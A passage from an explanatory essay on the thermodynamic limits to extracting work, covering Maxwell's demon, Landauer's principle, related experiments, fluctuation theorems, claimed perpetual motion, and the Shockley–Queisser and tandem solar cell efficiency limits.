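which is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. All of it came out of the surroundings as heat, and no heat went to anything colder, which Kelvin's wording of the second law forbids.

The work a demon can gain depends on how much information it has about which side the molecule is on. A demon that attached the weight without looking would be wrong half the time and would gain nothing on average. A demon that looks but gets the side wrong one time in ten must stop the partition before it reaches the end of the box, because otherwise a molecule on the wrong side would be squeezed into no space. Its best policy is to stop when the side it thinks holds the molecule fills 90% of the box. Its average gain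 is then 0.37kT, compared with 0.69kT for a demon that is always right.

### Landauer's principle and the demon's memory

Szilard concluded that measuring must use at least as much energy as the engine gains, a view Léon Brillouin later defended. In 1961, however, Rolf Landauer of IBM realised that some measurements need not create any entropy, but that erasing information always releases heat.

Consider a memory that holds 0 or 1 with equal probability. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one and the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2. The total entropy must not fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T this means taking in at least kT ln 2 of heat. This is Landauer's limit. It is exactly what Szilard's engine gains per bit. (Present computers release far more heat than this per operation.)

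Charles Bennett, also of IBM, applied the principle to the demon in 1982. In principle, measurement need not dissipate any energy, because a memory that starts blank ends up as "left" when the molecule is on the left and "right" when it is on the right. There are two possibilities both before and after the measurement, so none have merged. But at the end of the cycle, the molecule can move throughout the box again while the memory still holds the result. The engine has therefore not returned to its starting state, which was a condition of Carnot's theorem. The demon can continue for a while by writing each result on fresh memory, but the blank memory is then a hidden store that it uses up, like a tank of compressed gas. This store is very small, since a blank one-terabyte drive has room for 8 × 10¹² results, enough to extract 23 billionths of a joule of work at room temperature.

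A more intelligent demon could not erase fewer bits on average by compressing its records, because the results of Szilard's measurement are as random as coin tosses. If the results followed a pattern, the demon could have predicted them, and it would have learned less from measuring them.

The demon can erase its memory somewhere colder than the gas. With the gas at 600 K, each bit yields 5.74 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, and erasing the bit at 300 K takes half of that. The demon therefore turns a net 50% of the heat it drew from the gas into work, which is the Carnot limit between those temperatures. Even with perfect knowledge and skill, it only matches Carnot's reversible engine.

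In theory, information can be erased without expending energy. Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett showed in 2011 that erasure can instead draw on another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum. The entropy of the surroundings still rises, and Maxwell's demon uses up a supply of aligned spins instead of fuel.

### What a cleverer demon gains

The Sagawa–Ueda inequality of 2008 generalises Szilard's result to any system at constant temperature. It uses the free energy F, which is a system's energy minus its temperature times its entropy. Without measurement, the fall in free energy is the most work that anyone can extract. With measurement and feedback, the limit becomes

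W ≤ −ΔF + kT I,

where ΔF is the change in free energy and I is the information that the measurement gives about the system, counted so that one bit is ln 2, or 0.69. In Szilard's engine the free energy is the same at the start and the end, and a perfect measurement yields one bit, so the limit is kT ln 2. *Thermodynamics of Information* (2023) points out that this bound does not in itself reconcile the demon with the original second law. It only sets a benchmark for what feedback can achieve.

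The reconciliation must also count the energy used to measure and to erase the memory. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, derived the minimum for each and found that Landauer's limit holds for a symmetric memory, in which the states for 0 and 1 are alike. Other memories can take less energy to erase, but measuring with them then takes more. Measurement and erasure together require at least kT I. Subtracting this from the work gained leaves at most −ΔF, the same limit as without measurement. *Quantum Fluctuation Theorems* (2018) presents the same balance in terms of entropy, where the memory's unavoidable increase cancels the measured system's possible decrease. The right measure of information varies with the set-up. Horowitz and Sandberg (2014), in *Second-law-like inequalities with information and their interpretations*, compared several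 measures on a model of a particle cooled by feedback, and argued that each gives the least energy needed to obtain the information by a particular method of measurement.

A more capable demon can therefore extract more work by measuring more, but the work needed to make the measurements and erase the records rises by at least as much. Even before subtracting that work, the yield is small. A litre of air at room temperature has an entropy of about 8 joules per kelvin, so a complete description of its molecules would take roughly 8 × 10²³ bits, enough to fill 100 billion one-terabyte drives. This information could yield at most about 2,400 joules of work, enough to warm a cup of water by about 2 °C. Erasing the drives at the same temperature would use up all of that work.

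Better calculation does not avoid the energy requirement either. Even if a demon could compute every collision, a small error in a molecule's measured position would grow with each one. A longer forecast from a single measurement therefore needs more digits in that measurement, and those digits are information too.

Skill helps the demon waste less of the information it has. Yada, Stas and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing entropy reduction via iterative quantum information transfer*, studied this with the spin of an electron at a defect in diamond, cooled to 0.2 K. The spin started in a completely random state. Electronics measured it and responded within 50 nanoseconds, turning it towards a chosen state. They ran ten rounds in each of 7,000 trials. The entropy fell by less than the information gained, partly because the feedback used only the latest result. Using earlier results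 as well could lower the entropy further, within the same overall limit. Greater intelligence could bring this kind of improvement, but only until the demon uses all the information it gains.

The inequality limits how much work can be obtained from knowledge. It sets no maximum on how much a system can know or how well it can reason, so it is not the limit on intelligence that Lawrence is looking for.

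### Demons in the laboratory

Physicists could not test any of this until they could follow single particles. Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, used a microscopic bead that rotated around another one in water at room temperature. An electric field gave the bead an energy landscape like a spiral staircase. Random kicks from the water moved it up and down the steps, more often down. Whenever the apparatus detected that the bead had jumped up, it switched the field to stop it falling back, and over time the bead climbed. The bead gained more free energy than the field supplied as work, and the difference came from the heat of the water.

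The feedback had to act well within about 10 milliseconds, the time the bead took to settle on a step. *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) reports that the bead gained an average of 0.062kT more free energy than the work done on it. The information could have yielded at most 0.22kT, so the feedback achieved about 28% of the maximum. This figure excludes the energy used by the equipment that tracked the bead. A desktop computer drawing 100 watts uses about 4 × 10²³ times as much energy in a second as the bead gained from one measurement.

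A team in Lyon measured the heat released when one bit of memory is erased. They published the first results in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the work in more detail. Their memory was a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in liquid. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that a laser switching rapidly between two points created two traps, and the bead's position in one trap or the other stood for 0 or 1. The bead started in either trap with equal probability. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the traps, applied a force towards the chosen trap until the bead was in it, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's path. When they erased quickly, the heat was well above Landauer's limit, and as the cycles grew longer, the average settled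 at the limit. The heat fluctuates, so single runs can fall below the limit without breaking the second law, which applies to the average.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, confirmed this with a different kind of trap, in which electronics continually push the particle as if it were in a landscape with two valleys. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor. When the transfer erased no information, it could release much less heat than kT ln 2. The limit therefore seems to apply to erasure, as Landauer claimed, and not to every operation on a bit.

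Jonne Koski and colleagues built a close electrical counterpart of Szilard's engine (*Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, 2014). Two tiny metal islands take the place of the two halves of the box, and one extra electron can tunnel between them. The cycle begins with the electron equally likely to be on either island. A sensitive detector locates it, and a rapid change of voltage traps it there. As the voltage slowly returns to its starting value, the electron begins to hop between the islands again and draws heat from the metal, which the circuit collects as work. *Thermodynamics in Single-Electron Circuits and Superconducting Qubits* (2018), a review of such devices, reports that the predicted relation between work, free energy and information held to within 8%.

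In these experiments the demon was outside equipment, so its entropy was not measured. The group behind the single-electron engine later put a demon on the same chip as the system it acted on, and found that the system cooled while the demon warmed. *Realization of quantum Maxwell's demon with solid-state spins* (2017) reports a similar experiment with spins in diamond, which measured the entropy of both the system and the demon's memory before and after each operation. Several kinds of device have now passed such tests. The results cannot prove that no device will ever fail one, but they show that the demon's entropy increases by about as much as the theory predicts.

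### Whether the explanation is circular

The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton objected in 1998 that this argument against the demon assumes what it sets out to prove. They argued that if we assume the demon is a physical system that obeys the second law, it cannot break that law, and information adds nothing to the argument. If we don't assume this, we need some other reason to believe that erasing a bit must release heat. The derivation of Landauer's principle above has the first problem, since it assumed that total entropy cannot fall.

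Bennett accepted the criticism but kept the principle. He held that the principle explains how a demon fails, even if it does not independently prove that every demon must fail. Other defenders try to derive the principle without the second law. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* argues that it follows directly from statistical physics. One such argument is that the laws of motion never carry two different exact states of an isolated system into the same state. If erasure halves the number of possible states of the memory, the number of possible states of the surroundings must therefore at least double. Instead of the second law, this argument assumes that the surroundings start in a typical warm state, unconnected with the bit in the memory, which is a weaker assumption but still a substantive one.

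Norton has since made a different argument against the principle: thermal fluctuations would ruin the frictionless measurements and gentle expansions that textbook demons rely on. If he is right, a demon would face greater obstacles than Bennett thought.

Earman and Norton seem to be right that Landauer's principle cannot be the foundation of the second law. This matters less for predicting what machines can do, because the case for the second law rests on nearly two centuries of experience with engines, refrigerators and chemical reactions, not on an argument about memory. Landauer's principle adds an explanation of why knowledge is no exception to the law.

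### Quantum demons

Recent work has reopened the dispute about which step in the demon's cycle must increase entropy. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure*, argues that Brillouin was essentially right and that Bennett's measurement without an entropy increase works only for idealised classical particles. A real molecule is a quantum object, and localising it in one half of the box increases entropy because of the uncertainty principle. *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that the increase occurs whether or not anyone ever learns the result. This is a minority view. If it is correct, the entropy increase comes earlier in the cycle, but the demon still cannot avoid it.

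*Maxwell's Demon* goes further and concludes that quantum mechanics upholds the second law. Minagawa, Mohammady and colleagues (2023), in *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, reach a different result. They noticed that Sagawa and Ueda's proofs relied on several assumptions about the measurement that usually contradict one another, and they removed them. Their model contains the measured system, the demon's memory, a register for the results and two heat baths at the same temperature. With a different measure of information, they found that the net work after erasure is at most

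−ΔF − TΔS,

where ΔS is the change in the total entropy of the system, memory and register during the measurement. If ΔS is zero or positive, as it is for the idealised measurements of earlier proofs, the second law is safe. But the axioms of quantum theory also allow measurements that make ΔS negative, for example by leaving the memory in the same state whatever the result. Minagawa and colleagues constructed one that violates the second law even after the demon has erased its records.

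They conclude that the second law does not follow from quantum theory and must be a separate principle, which supports Earman and Norton's suspicion of attempts to derive it. They also show that if the second law holds for the whole process, the balance between information and work follows for every measurement and every kind of feedback.

The counterexample treats the reading of the memory as a single step that exchanges no heat with its surroundings, and it leaves out the equipment that performs this step, so it is not a design for an engine. The argument from the laws of motion doesn't apply to it either, because that argument covers only isolated systems. In Nagoya University's *No quantum exorcism for Maxwell's demon (but it doesn't need one)*, co-author Francesco Buscemi says that any quantum process can be carried out without violating the second law, by adding more systems until the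 balance is restored. A laboratory that tried to build the counterexample would probably find the missing entropy in its apparatus.

Quantum engines can still exceed some well-known benchmarks. *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (Wei, Hong and colleagues, July 2026) reports an engine made from a single calcium ion. Measuring a quantum system generally disturbs it, and in this engine the disturbance supplies energy in place of a hot body. Depending on the result of the measurement, either microwaves drive the ion through a cycle that extracts work or lasers return it to a cold state. The efficiency settled at 59.1%, with an uncertainty of 1.6 percentage points, compared with a limit of 50% for a comparable engine that runs on the Otto cycle, an idealised version of the cycle in a petrol engine.

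The Otto figure is a limit for one class of engine designs, so exceeding it breaks no physical law. The 59.1% includes the energy that the measurement puts in and a calculated amount for resetting part of the demon's memory, though the experiment did not carry out that reset. It excludes the energy needed to erase the record of results. The apparatus also did not respond to each result as it came. Reading the ion heats it, so the team first collected the statistics, then cooled the ion again and prepared it in the state that each result would have left. The energy gap at the start of each cycle is about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ joules, about a billionth of what Szilard's engine would gain from one bit at room temperature.

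Theory published around the same time suggests that such engines obey ordinary thermodynamics. *Impact of Information on Quantum Heat Engines* (2025) shows that when the analysis includes the demon's memory, an engine with feedback obeys the same inequality as a standard heat engine with one additional heat bath. *No-Go Theorem for Quantum Heat Engines Powered Purely by Quantum Measurements* (2026) proves that measurement alone cannot keep an engine running steadily. The engine also needs a step that lowers its entropy, such as feedback or contact with a heat bath.

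## Whether the laws behind the limits could be overturned

A designer cannot get around the second law of thermodynamics by knowing more, but might still hope for new physics in which that law, or the conservation of energy, fails. Energy conservation follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics, whereas the second law rests on probability.

### Why energy is conserved, and where it isn't

Suppose gravity were weaker on Mondays than on Tuesdays. A machine could use 98 joules to lift a 1 kg weight 10 metres on Monday, recover 108 joules by lowering it on Tuesday, and gain 10 joules every week without fuel. The machine is impossible because gravity does not vary in this way.

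In 1915 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of a system's laws of motion gives the system a conserved quantity, a result now called Noether's theorem. If the laws are the same everywhere, momentum is conserved, and if they are the same at all times, energy is conserved. An unknown particle or force could therefore make it possible to create energy only if the laws governing it changed with time.

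General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, complicates this because space itself can change with time. In *The Expanding Universe*, Davis (2025) calculates how the energy changes in a region that grows with the universe. If the universe doubles in width, the region's volume grows eightfold. The energy of its slow-moving matter stays the same, but the energy of its light halves because the expansion doubles each wavelength. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps the same density in the standard model, so the region ends up with eight times as much of it. These changes don't cancel. The expansion breaks the symmetry in time, so no constant total energy can be defined.

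Physicists disagree about how to describe this. Davis holds that the light loses no energy and only looks less energetic to observers moving away from its source. Aoki (2025), in *Is energy conserved in general relativity?*, thinks the energy of matter really does change, as if matter were doing work on a piston made of spacetime. He also argues, as a personal view, that gravity has no energy of its own to make up the difference. *On the Status of Conservation Laws in Physics* (2019) finds no reason to expect exact conservation for the whole universe, while *Progress and Gravity* (2019) argues instead that general relativity has infinitely many conserved energies. The dispute is as old as general relativity. *E. Noether's Discovery of the Deep Connection Between Symmetries and Conservation Laws* recounts how Noether's work confirmed David Hilbert's claim that the theory has only "improper"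 energy theorems.

None of this helps an engineer much, because energy is still conserved at every point and in every interaction. With Davis's figures for the expansion rate and the share of dark energy, an Earth-sized region that expanded with the universe would gain dark energy at only about 4 millionths of a watt. The Earth itself doesn't expand, because gravity and the forces between atoms hold it together. No one knows how to run a machine on dark energy either, which has the same density everywhere in the standard model.

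### The second law as a matter of odds

The astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote in 1928 that the second law of thermodynamics "holds the supreme position among the laws of Nature", and that a theory which contradicted it had no hope. D'Abramo (2011), in *The Peculiar Status of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, finds this odd, because the law is only statistical. Under Newton's laws, a body with no force on it always keeps its velocity, whereas the second law only makes a fall in entropy very unlikely. The molecules of a gas could all gather in one half of their container by chance, which would lower the gas's entropy.

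D'Abramo calculates how long this would take in a container one metre long. With 36 molecules of hydrogen at room temperature, it happens about once a year. With 2 × 10²³ molecules, a more ordinary amount of gas, the average wait is about 10 to the power of 6 × 10²² seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Even the yearly event with 36 molecules would be hard to exploit, because nobody knows when it will happen. D'Abramo compares this to a lack of technology, and Maxwell also thought that people can't sort molecules, "not being clever enough". But a machine that waits for the right moment has to monitor the gas and record the results, so it is a Maxwell's demon and has to erase its memory.

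Fluctuation theorems, which physicists have developed since the 1990s, put exact odds on such reversals. They start from the fact that the laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. If a film shows molecules obeying these laws, so does the same film run backwards. The forward and backward versions differ only in how likely their starting states are, and in surroundings at temperature T, a state with extra energy E is less likely by a factor of e^(−E/kT). In the simplest case this gives

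P(Σ = A) / P(Σ = −A) = e^A,

where Σ is the entropy that a process creates, in units of Boltzmann's constant k. A process that creates 5 units of entropy is about 150 times as likely as one that destroys 5. The second law follows, because each reversal is rarer than the matching forward event and the average of Σ therefore cannot be negative.

A related theorem, that e^(−Σ) averages exactly 1, limits what a machine could gain by luck. Suppose a machine takes heat from surroundings at a single temperature T, turns it into work W and returns to its starting state. This destroys A = W/kT units of entropy. If such runs had probability p, they would contribute at least p × e^A to the average, so p is at most e^(−A).

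Take one nanojoule, enough to lift a milligram grain of sand by a tenth of a millimetre. At 300 K, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so A is

10⁻⁹ / (4.14 × 10⁻²¹) = 2.4 × 10¹¹,

and the chance of getting this work unaided is at most e^(−2.4 × 10¹¹). Written as a decimal, that is a point followed by about 100 billion zeros. A trillion trillion machines, each trying a trillion times a second for the age of the universe, would improve the odds by only 54 of those zeros. *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024) applies the same reasoning to a shattered glass, whose chance of reassembling itself is also exponentially small.

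In very small systems, reversals are common enough to measure. Wang, Sevick and colleagues (2002), in *Experimental demonstration of violations of the second law of thermodynamics*, used a focused laser to hold a latex bead 6.3 thousandths of a millimetre wide in water, and moved the water past it. According to Carberry's *Fluctuation Relations*, a set of slides, the team recorded 540 runs, each with ten seconds of movement at 1.25 thousandths of a millimetre per second. Normally the laser does work on the bead as the bead drags through the water, and that work becomes heat. Sometimes random kicks from the water molecules pushed the bead along instead, and the flow of energy reversed. Physics World's *Small systems defy second law* reports that these reversals occurred over periods of about a tenth of a second, became rarer over longer periods and disappeared above two seconds.

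Nieuwenhuizen and Allahverdyan (2002) disputed the word "violations" in the experimental paper's title. In *Comment on "Experimental violations of the second law of thermodynamics"*, they replied that no version of the law they knew of required every run to create entropy. The law concerns the average, which was positive in this experiment, so they counted the data as a confirmation. This seems right, and Salazar (2021), in *Detailed fluctuation theorem bounds apparent violations of the second law*, likewise calls such reversals only "apparent" violations. He shows that they must happen with a minimum frequency that depends on how much entropy the process creates on average, so a tiny machine that wastes very little energy must occasionally run backwards.

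Wang and colleagues had tested a summed form of the theorem, which compares all the reversed runs with all the normal ones. In *Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (2004), Carberry, Reid and colleagues tested the formula above directly by changing the strength of the laser trap over 2,100 cycles, and the formula held.

### The argument from replaced theories

In the philosophy of science, the pessimistic induction is the argument that physicists will one day replace today's theories, as they replaced Newton's. The usual reply is that a successful new theory keeps the old one's results wherever they had been well tested. For example, the kinetic energy of a turbine blade moving at 500 metres per second differs by about two parts in a trillion between Einstein's mechanics and Newton's.

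The limit on heat engines has already survived two such changes, the end of Carnot's fluid theory of heat and the arrival of quantum mechanics. It could survive them because the statistical argument for it hardly depends on which particles exist or what forces act between them. The argument assumes a low-entropy starting point and laws that never merge two different states of an isolated system into one.

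Experiments have overturned some trusted principles. Until 1957, physicists believed that the laws of nature were the same for left and right. Chien-Shiung Wu's team then found that radioactive cobalt nuclei emit electrons mostly in the direction opposite to their spin. But the principle failed where it had not been tested, since Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang had pointed out a year earlier that there was no evidence for it in the weak force, which causes this kind of decay.

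A similar decay once cast doubt on energy conservation, but the law held. Some nuclei emit electrons with varying amounts of energy, usually less than the nuclei lose, and Niels Bohr suggested that energy might be conserved only on average. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle carried off the rest. Experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Black holes seemed to be an exception to the second law, because anything that fell in appeared to take its entropy out of the universe, until Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking concluded in the 1970s that black holes have entropy of their own.

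There may well be surprises in physics, but they are most likely under conditions nobody has tested, such as the interior of a black hole or the first instants of the universe. People have tested thermodynamics most thoroughly at the temperatures and pressures of engines, refrigerators and chemical plants. A superintelligence might find new physics that we would miss, but it could find an exception to the second law only if one exists. It would then have to build a machine that works under the conditions where the exception occurs.

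### Claimed exceptions and perpetual motion

Some physicists think the second law of thermodynamics has exceptions. Vladislav Čápek and Daniel Sheehan collected many candidates in their 2005 book *Challenges to the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. In a later paper, quoted in *Reasoning and Logical-Proofs of the Fundamental Laws* (2023), Sheehan and his co-authors counted roughly three dozen theoretical proposals in mainstream journals and said that more than half had "resisted resolution". *Reasoning and Logical-Proofs* replies that the other proposals have failed and that nobody has verified any of the three dozen. A proposal may also be unresolved only because nobody has taken the trouble to find its mistake.

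In *What is the second law of thermodynamics*, Gyftopoulos and Beretta reject all of the book's challenges. But their argument won't settle the matter for most physicists because it relies on their own theory, which adds new kinds of states to quantum mechanics and treats entropy as a property of even a single particle.

D'Abramo proposes a version of Szilard's one-molecule engine in which nobody needs to know which side of the partition the molecule is on. A piston first closes up the empty half, whichever it is, and then compresses the molecule into a quarter of the original volume, which takes kT ln 2 of work. Once the partition is removed, the molecule expands to the full volume and does kT ln 4 of work. The net gain would be kT ln 2 per cycle, without measurement or memory.

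D'Abramo doesn't think his engine would work. He blames friction and the random motion of its parts, and takes this as evidence that erasing information is not what defeats Maxwell's demon. But his design seems to include a memory. The sliding cylinder that carries the partition ends up in one of two places, which records which side the molecule was on. The cylinder has to return to the middle before the next cycle, and moving it there from either place erases that record.

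Inventors have been trying to build perpetual motion machines for much longer. Around 1230 the French draughtsman Villard de Honnecourt drew a wheel with hinged weights that was supposed to stay heavier on one side. In such wheels the weights on one side hang further out, but there are fewer of them, and the wheel comes to rest. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, but inventors still announce them. In 2006 the Irish company Steorn claimed that its magnetic device produced free energy and invited scientists to test it. In 2009 its jury unanimously found that the company had not shown that the device produced any energy.

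Another kind of machine would conserve energy but break the second law. In the early 1880s John Gamgee offered the United States Navy an engine that would run on the warmth of its surroundings. Liquid ammonia boils at −33 °C, so ordinary warmth would produce enough vapour to drive a piston. Gamgee expected the vapour to cool as it expanded and turn back into liquid. But to complete the cycle, the engine needs somewhere colder to release heat, and a ship has no such place unless it uses work for refrigeration.

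These failures are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the inventors didn't understand the machines they were building. Better evidence comes from cases where the second law predicts a number. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, so freezing water can lift a heavy load. If it froze at 0 °C under the load, one could remove the load, melt the ice at 0 °C and start again, getting work from heat at a single temperature, which the second law forbids. James Thomson therefore concluded in 1849 that pressure must lower the freezing point, and calculated a drop of about 0.0075 °C per atmosphere. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, measured the drop the next year and found close agreement. Engineers and chemists now rely on many such relations, and an error in the second law would show up in their measurements.

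### A richer source is not a broken law

New physics has sometimes given people vastly more energy without breaking either law. The hydrogen in water can release energy by fusing into helium, as hydrogen does in stars. Nineteenth-century chemists saw water as spent fuel because it is what remains after hydrogen burns. Four hydrogen atoms have a mass of 4.0313 atomic units and a helium atom has 4.0026, so about 0.7% of the mass disappears in fusion. By E = mc², this releases 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram of hydrogen.

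| Process | Share of mass released as energy | Joules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Burning petrol (counting the oxygen) | about 0.00000001% | 1 × 10⁷ |
| Splitting uranium-235 | 0.09% | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Gas spiralling into a black hole that doesn't spin | up to 5.7% | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Gas spiralling into a black hole at the maximum spin | up to 42% | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
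| Matter meeting antimatter | 100% | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

The black hole figures are the energy that gas releases on its way to the innermost stable orbit. The 42% figure (1 − 1/√3) requires a black hole spinning at the maximum possible rate. Black holes that grow by taking in gas probably spin slightly slower than that, which lowers the figure to roughly 30%. Antimatter is not really an energy source, because there is no known supply to mine and making it takes at least as much energy as it releases.

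A fuel that yields more energy doesn't make an engine more efficient if the temperatures stay the same. If a fusion reactor heats steam to 800 K and the plant's cooling water is at 300 K, the engine can turn at most 62.5% of the heat into work. The limit would be the same if coal heated the steam to 800 K, but the fusion plant would get tens of millions of times as much heat from each kilogram of fuel as a coal plant.

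Engineers in 1850 could not have known how much energy a kilogram of water held. We now know that E = mc² sets a maximum for any material, so even an undiscovered process could release only about 140 times as much energy from a kilogram of hydrogen as fusion does.

### What would count as an exception

Some machines seem to run without a source of energy because nobody has noticed the source. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox built a clock that ran on changes in air pressure and never needed winding. A convincing test has to rule out outside sources like that, as well as energy stored inside the machine.

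To test whether a sealed 1 kg box breaks the second law, experimenters could put it in an insulated bath of 100 kg of water at a single temperature, shielded from light, radio waves and vibration, and draw 1 watt of electrical power from the box through a wire. If the box held petrol and oxygen, it would run for less than four months, even if it turned all of their energy into electricity. A nuclear source could last far longer, so a long run alone wouldn't show that the box broke the law. A box that did would have to take its energy from the water, which would cool by about 0.2 °C a day, while a hidden store of energy would leave the water no colder. If the power continued after every possible store had run out, and the water still didn't cool, energy conservation would be in doubt.

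A box that reliably turned heat at a single temperature into even one nanojoule of work per cycle would be enough to show an exception to the second law, provided that other laboratories could build it and get the same result. Chance cannot plausibly supply that much energy. Sheehan's group has reported steady temperature differences inside a heated cavity, which the second law would not allow at equilibrium. A heat engine that ran on those differences for months, with every input measured, would be such an exception.

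## Limits that hold only for one kind of design

Several well-known limits hold for only one kind of design, and engineers have exceeded them by building machines that don't meet one of the assumptions behind the calculation. In each case a universal limit still applies, and sometimes it isn't much higher.

### Solar cells with one absorbing material

A solar cell absorbs light in a semiconductor, a material whose electrons can have energies in a lower or an upper range but not in the range between them. The width of that middle range is the band gap. A photon (a particle of light) with more energy than the band gap can lift an electron into the upper range, where the cell's contacts can collect it. Physicists measure these energies in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through one volt.

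In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the highest efficiency such a cell could have. Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues (2019), in *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed*, reduce the model to five assumptions:

1. The cell absorbs every photon with more energy than the gap and none with less.
2. Each absorbed photon frees exactly one electron.
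3. Freed electrons cool to the temperature of the cell, which is also the temperature of its surroundings.
4. An electron that falls back across the gap always emits a photon.
5. The contacts collect electrons perfectly and without resistance.

The model also has only one absorbing material, and no lens or mirror concentrates the sunlight.

Gallium arsenide, for example, has a band gap of 1.42 eV. Full sunshine brings about 1,000 watts to each square metre. Infrared photons below 1.42 eV pass through unused. A blue-green photon of 2.5 eV frees one electron, which loses the surplus 1.08 eV as heat within about ten trillionths of a second. Based on figures from Guillemoles and colleagues, the absorbed photons can drive a current of at most 321 amperes. At 1.42 eV per electron, that leaves 456 of the 1,000 watts.

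The cell can't deliver all of the 456 watts, because it also has to emit light. In the dark, a cell at the temperature of its surroundings absorbs some of their faint thermal radiation. It must emit exactly as much, since otherwise it would heat up or cool down by itself, against the second law. A good absorber is therefore also a good emitter. The emission grows tenfold for about every 60 millivolts across the cell, which gives a current of

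J = J_sc − J_0 (e^(qV/kT) − 1),

where J_sc is the 321 amperes, J_0 is the emission in the dark expressed as a current, q is the charge of an electron and V is the voltage. At 1.157 volts the cell emits as many photons as it absorbs and no current is left. The best compromise is about 1.06 volts, where 313 amperes remain. The cell then delivers 332 watts, an efficiency of 33.2%.

A larger gap lets more photons through unabsorbed, and a smaller one wastes more of each absorbed photon's energy. *Photo-physics of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Semiconductor Thin Films* (2023) gives the maximum efficiency, called the Shockley–Queisser limit, as 33.7% at a gap of 1.34 eV. Shockley and Queisser's own figure was about 30%, because they treated the sun as a simple glowing body instead of using the spectrum that reaches the ground. The best large silicon cell reaches 28.1%, according to pv magazine's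 *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026).

### Ways past 33.7%

The most successful way past the limit is to use more than one absorber. In a tandem cell, the upper layer has a large band gap and absorbs the high-energy photons, and the layer below has a smaller gap and absorbs many of the photons that pass through. Less energy turns into heat, and fewer photons go unabsorbed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, in *Tabulated Values of the Shockley–Queisser Limit for Tandem Solar Cells*, put the maximum efficiency at 45% for two layers with gaps of 1.60 and 0.95 eV, and at 51% for three layers.

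Silicon's gap of about 1.1 eV is not quite ideal for the lower layer. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) gives a limit of up to 43% for silicon under a layer of perovskite, a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit as thin films. On 14 July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi presented such a cell with an efficiency of 35.5%. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026) reports that the European Solar Test Installation certified the result. pv magazine's *JinkoSolar claims 35.24% efficiency for perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell* (2026) covers a rival's slightly lower claim from November, so LONGi's result appears to be the record for this type of cell. LONGi has also made a 261 cm² tandem cell with an efficiency of 34.3%, so the advantage over a single absorber also holds at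 larger sizes.

Concentrating the light helps for a different reason. The sun covers only a small patch of the sky, but an ordinary cell emits in all directions. A perfect lens could make the sun seem to fill the whole sky, giving the cell about 46,000 times as much light without increasing its emission at a given voltage. *Thermodynamic Limits of Energy Harvesting from Outgoing Thermal Radiation* (Buddhiraju, Santhanam and Fan, 2017) gives a limit of 40.7% for one absorber under these conditions. In 2022, the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE combined both methods and reached 47.6% with a four-layer cell in sunlight concentrated 665 times.

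Some solar cells claimed to beat the Shockley-Queisser limit are using another form of concentration. *The Shockley-Queisser limit for nanostructured solar cells* (2014) finds that a cell with tiny structures such as nanowires could reach 42% efficiency in ordinary sunlight with a single absorber. A flat cell would need a lens to reach that efficiency.

The Shockley-Queisser limit assumes an ideal absorber, one that absorbs every photon above the gap. Bercx, Saniz and colleagues (2017), in *Exceeding the Shockley-Queisser limit within the detailed balance framework*, found that a layer of finite thickness, which lets some of those photons through, can exceed the limit calculated for its material. The layer absorbs less light but also emits less, and sometimes the benefit of lower emission is larger than the loss from lower absorption. This is most likely in materials with small gaps, whose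 individual limits can be well below 33.7%.

A photon with several times the energy of the gap could also free several electrons. *Enhanced energy conversion efficiencies of solar cells by multiple carrier excitation* allows up to eight per photon and puts the limit under 1,000-fold concentration at 58%, compared with 38% for one electron per photon. The journal has published an erratum, so the exact figures need some caution. A cell could also collect the electrons before they cool. Marti and Araújo (1996), in *Limiting efficiencies for photovoltaic energy conversion in multigap systems*, say that the limit for such a cell is essentially the same as for an unlimited stack of ordinary ones. Departing from the assumptions about falling electrons and perfect contacts would not raise the limit, because a real cell that does so only loses energy.

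### What sunlight itself allows

| Converter | Ceiling in plain sunlight | Ceiling at full concentration |
|---|---|---|
| One absorber | 33.7% | 40.7% |
| Two absorbers | 45% | 55% |
| Three absorbers | 51% | 63% |
| Unlimited absorbers | 68% | 86.8% |
| Any device | 93.3% | 93.3% |

These figures come from slightly different models of the solar spectrum, but these differences are small compared with the steps in the table. Even the 68% limit for unlimited layers applies only to cells that emit towards the whole sky. Marti and Araújo show that cells which emitted only back towards the sun could reach 86.8% without concentrating sunlight.

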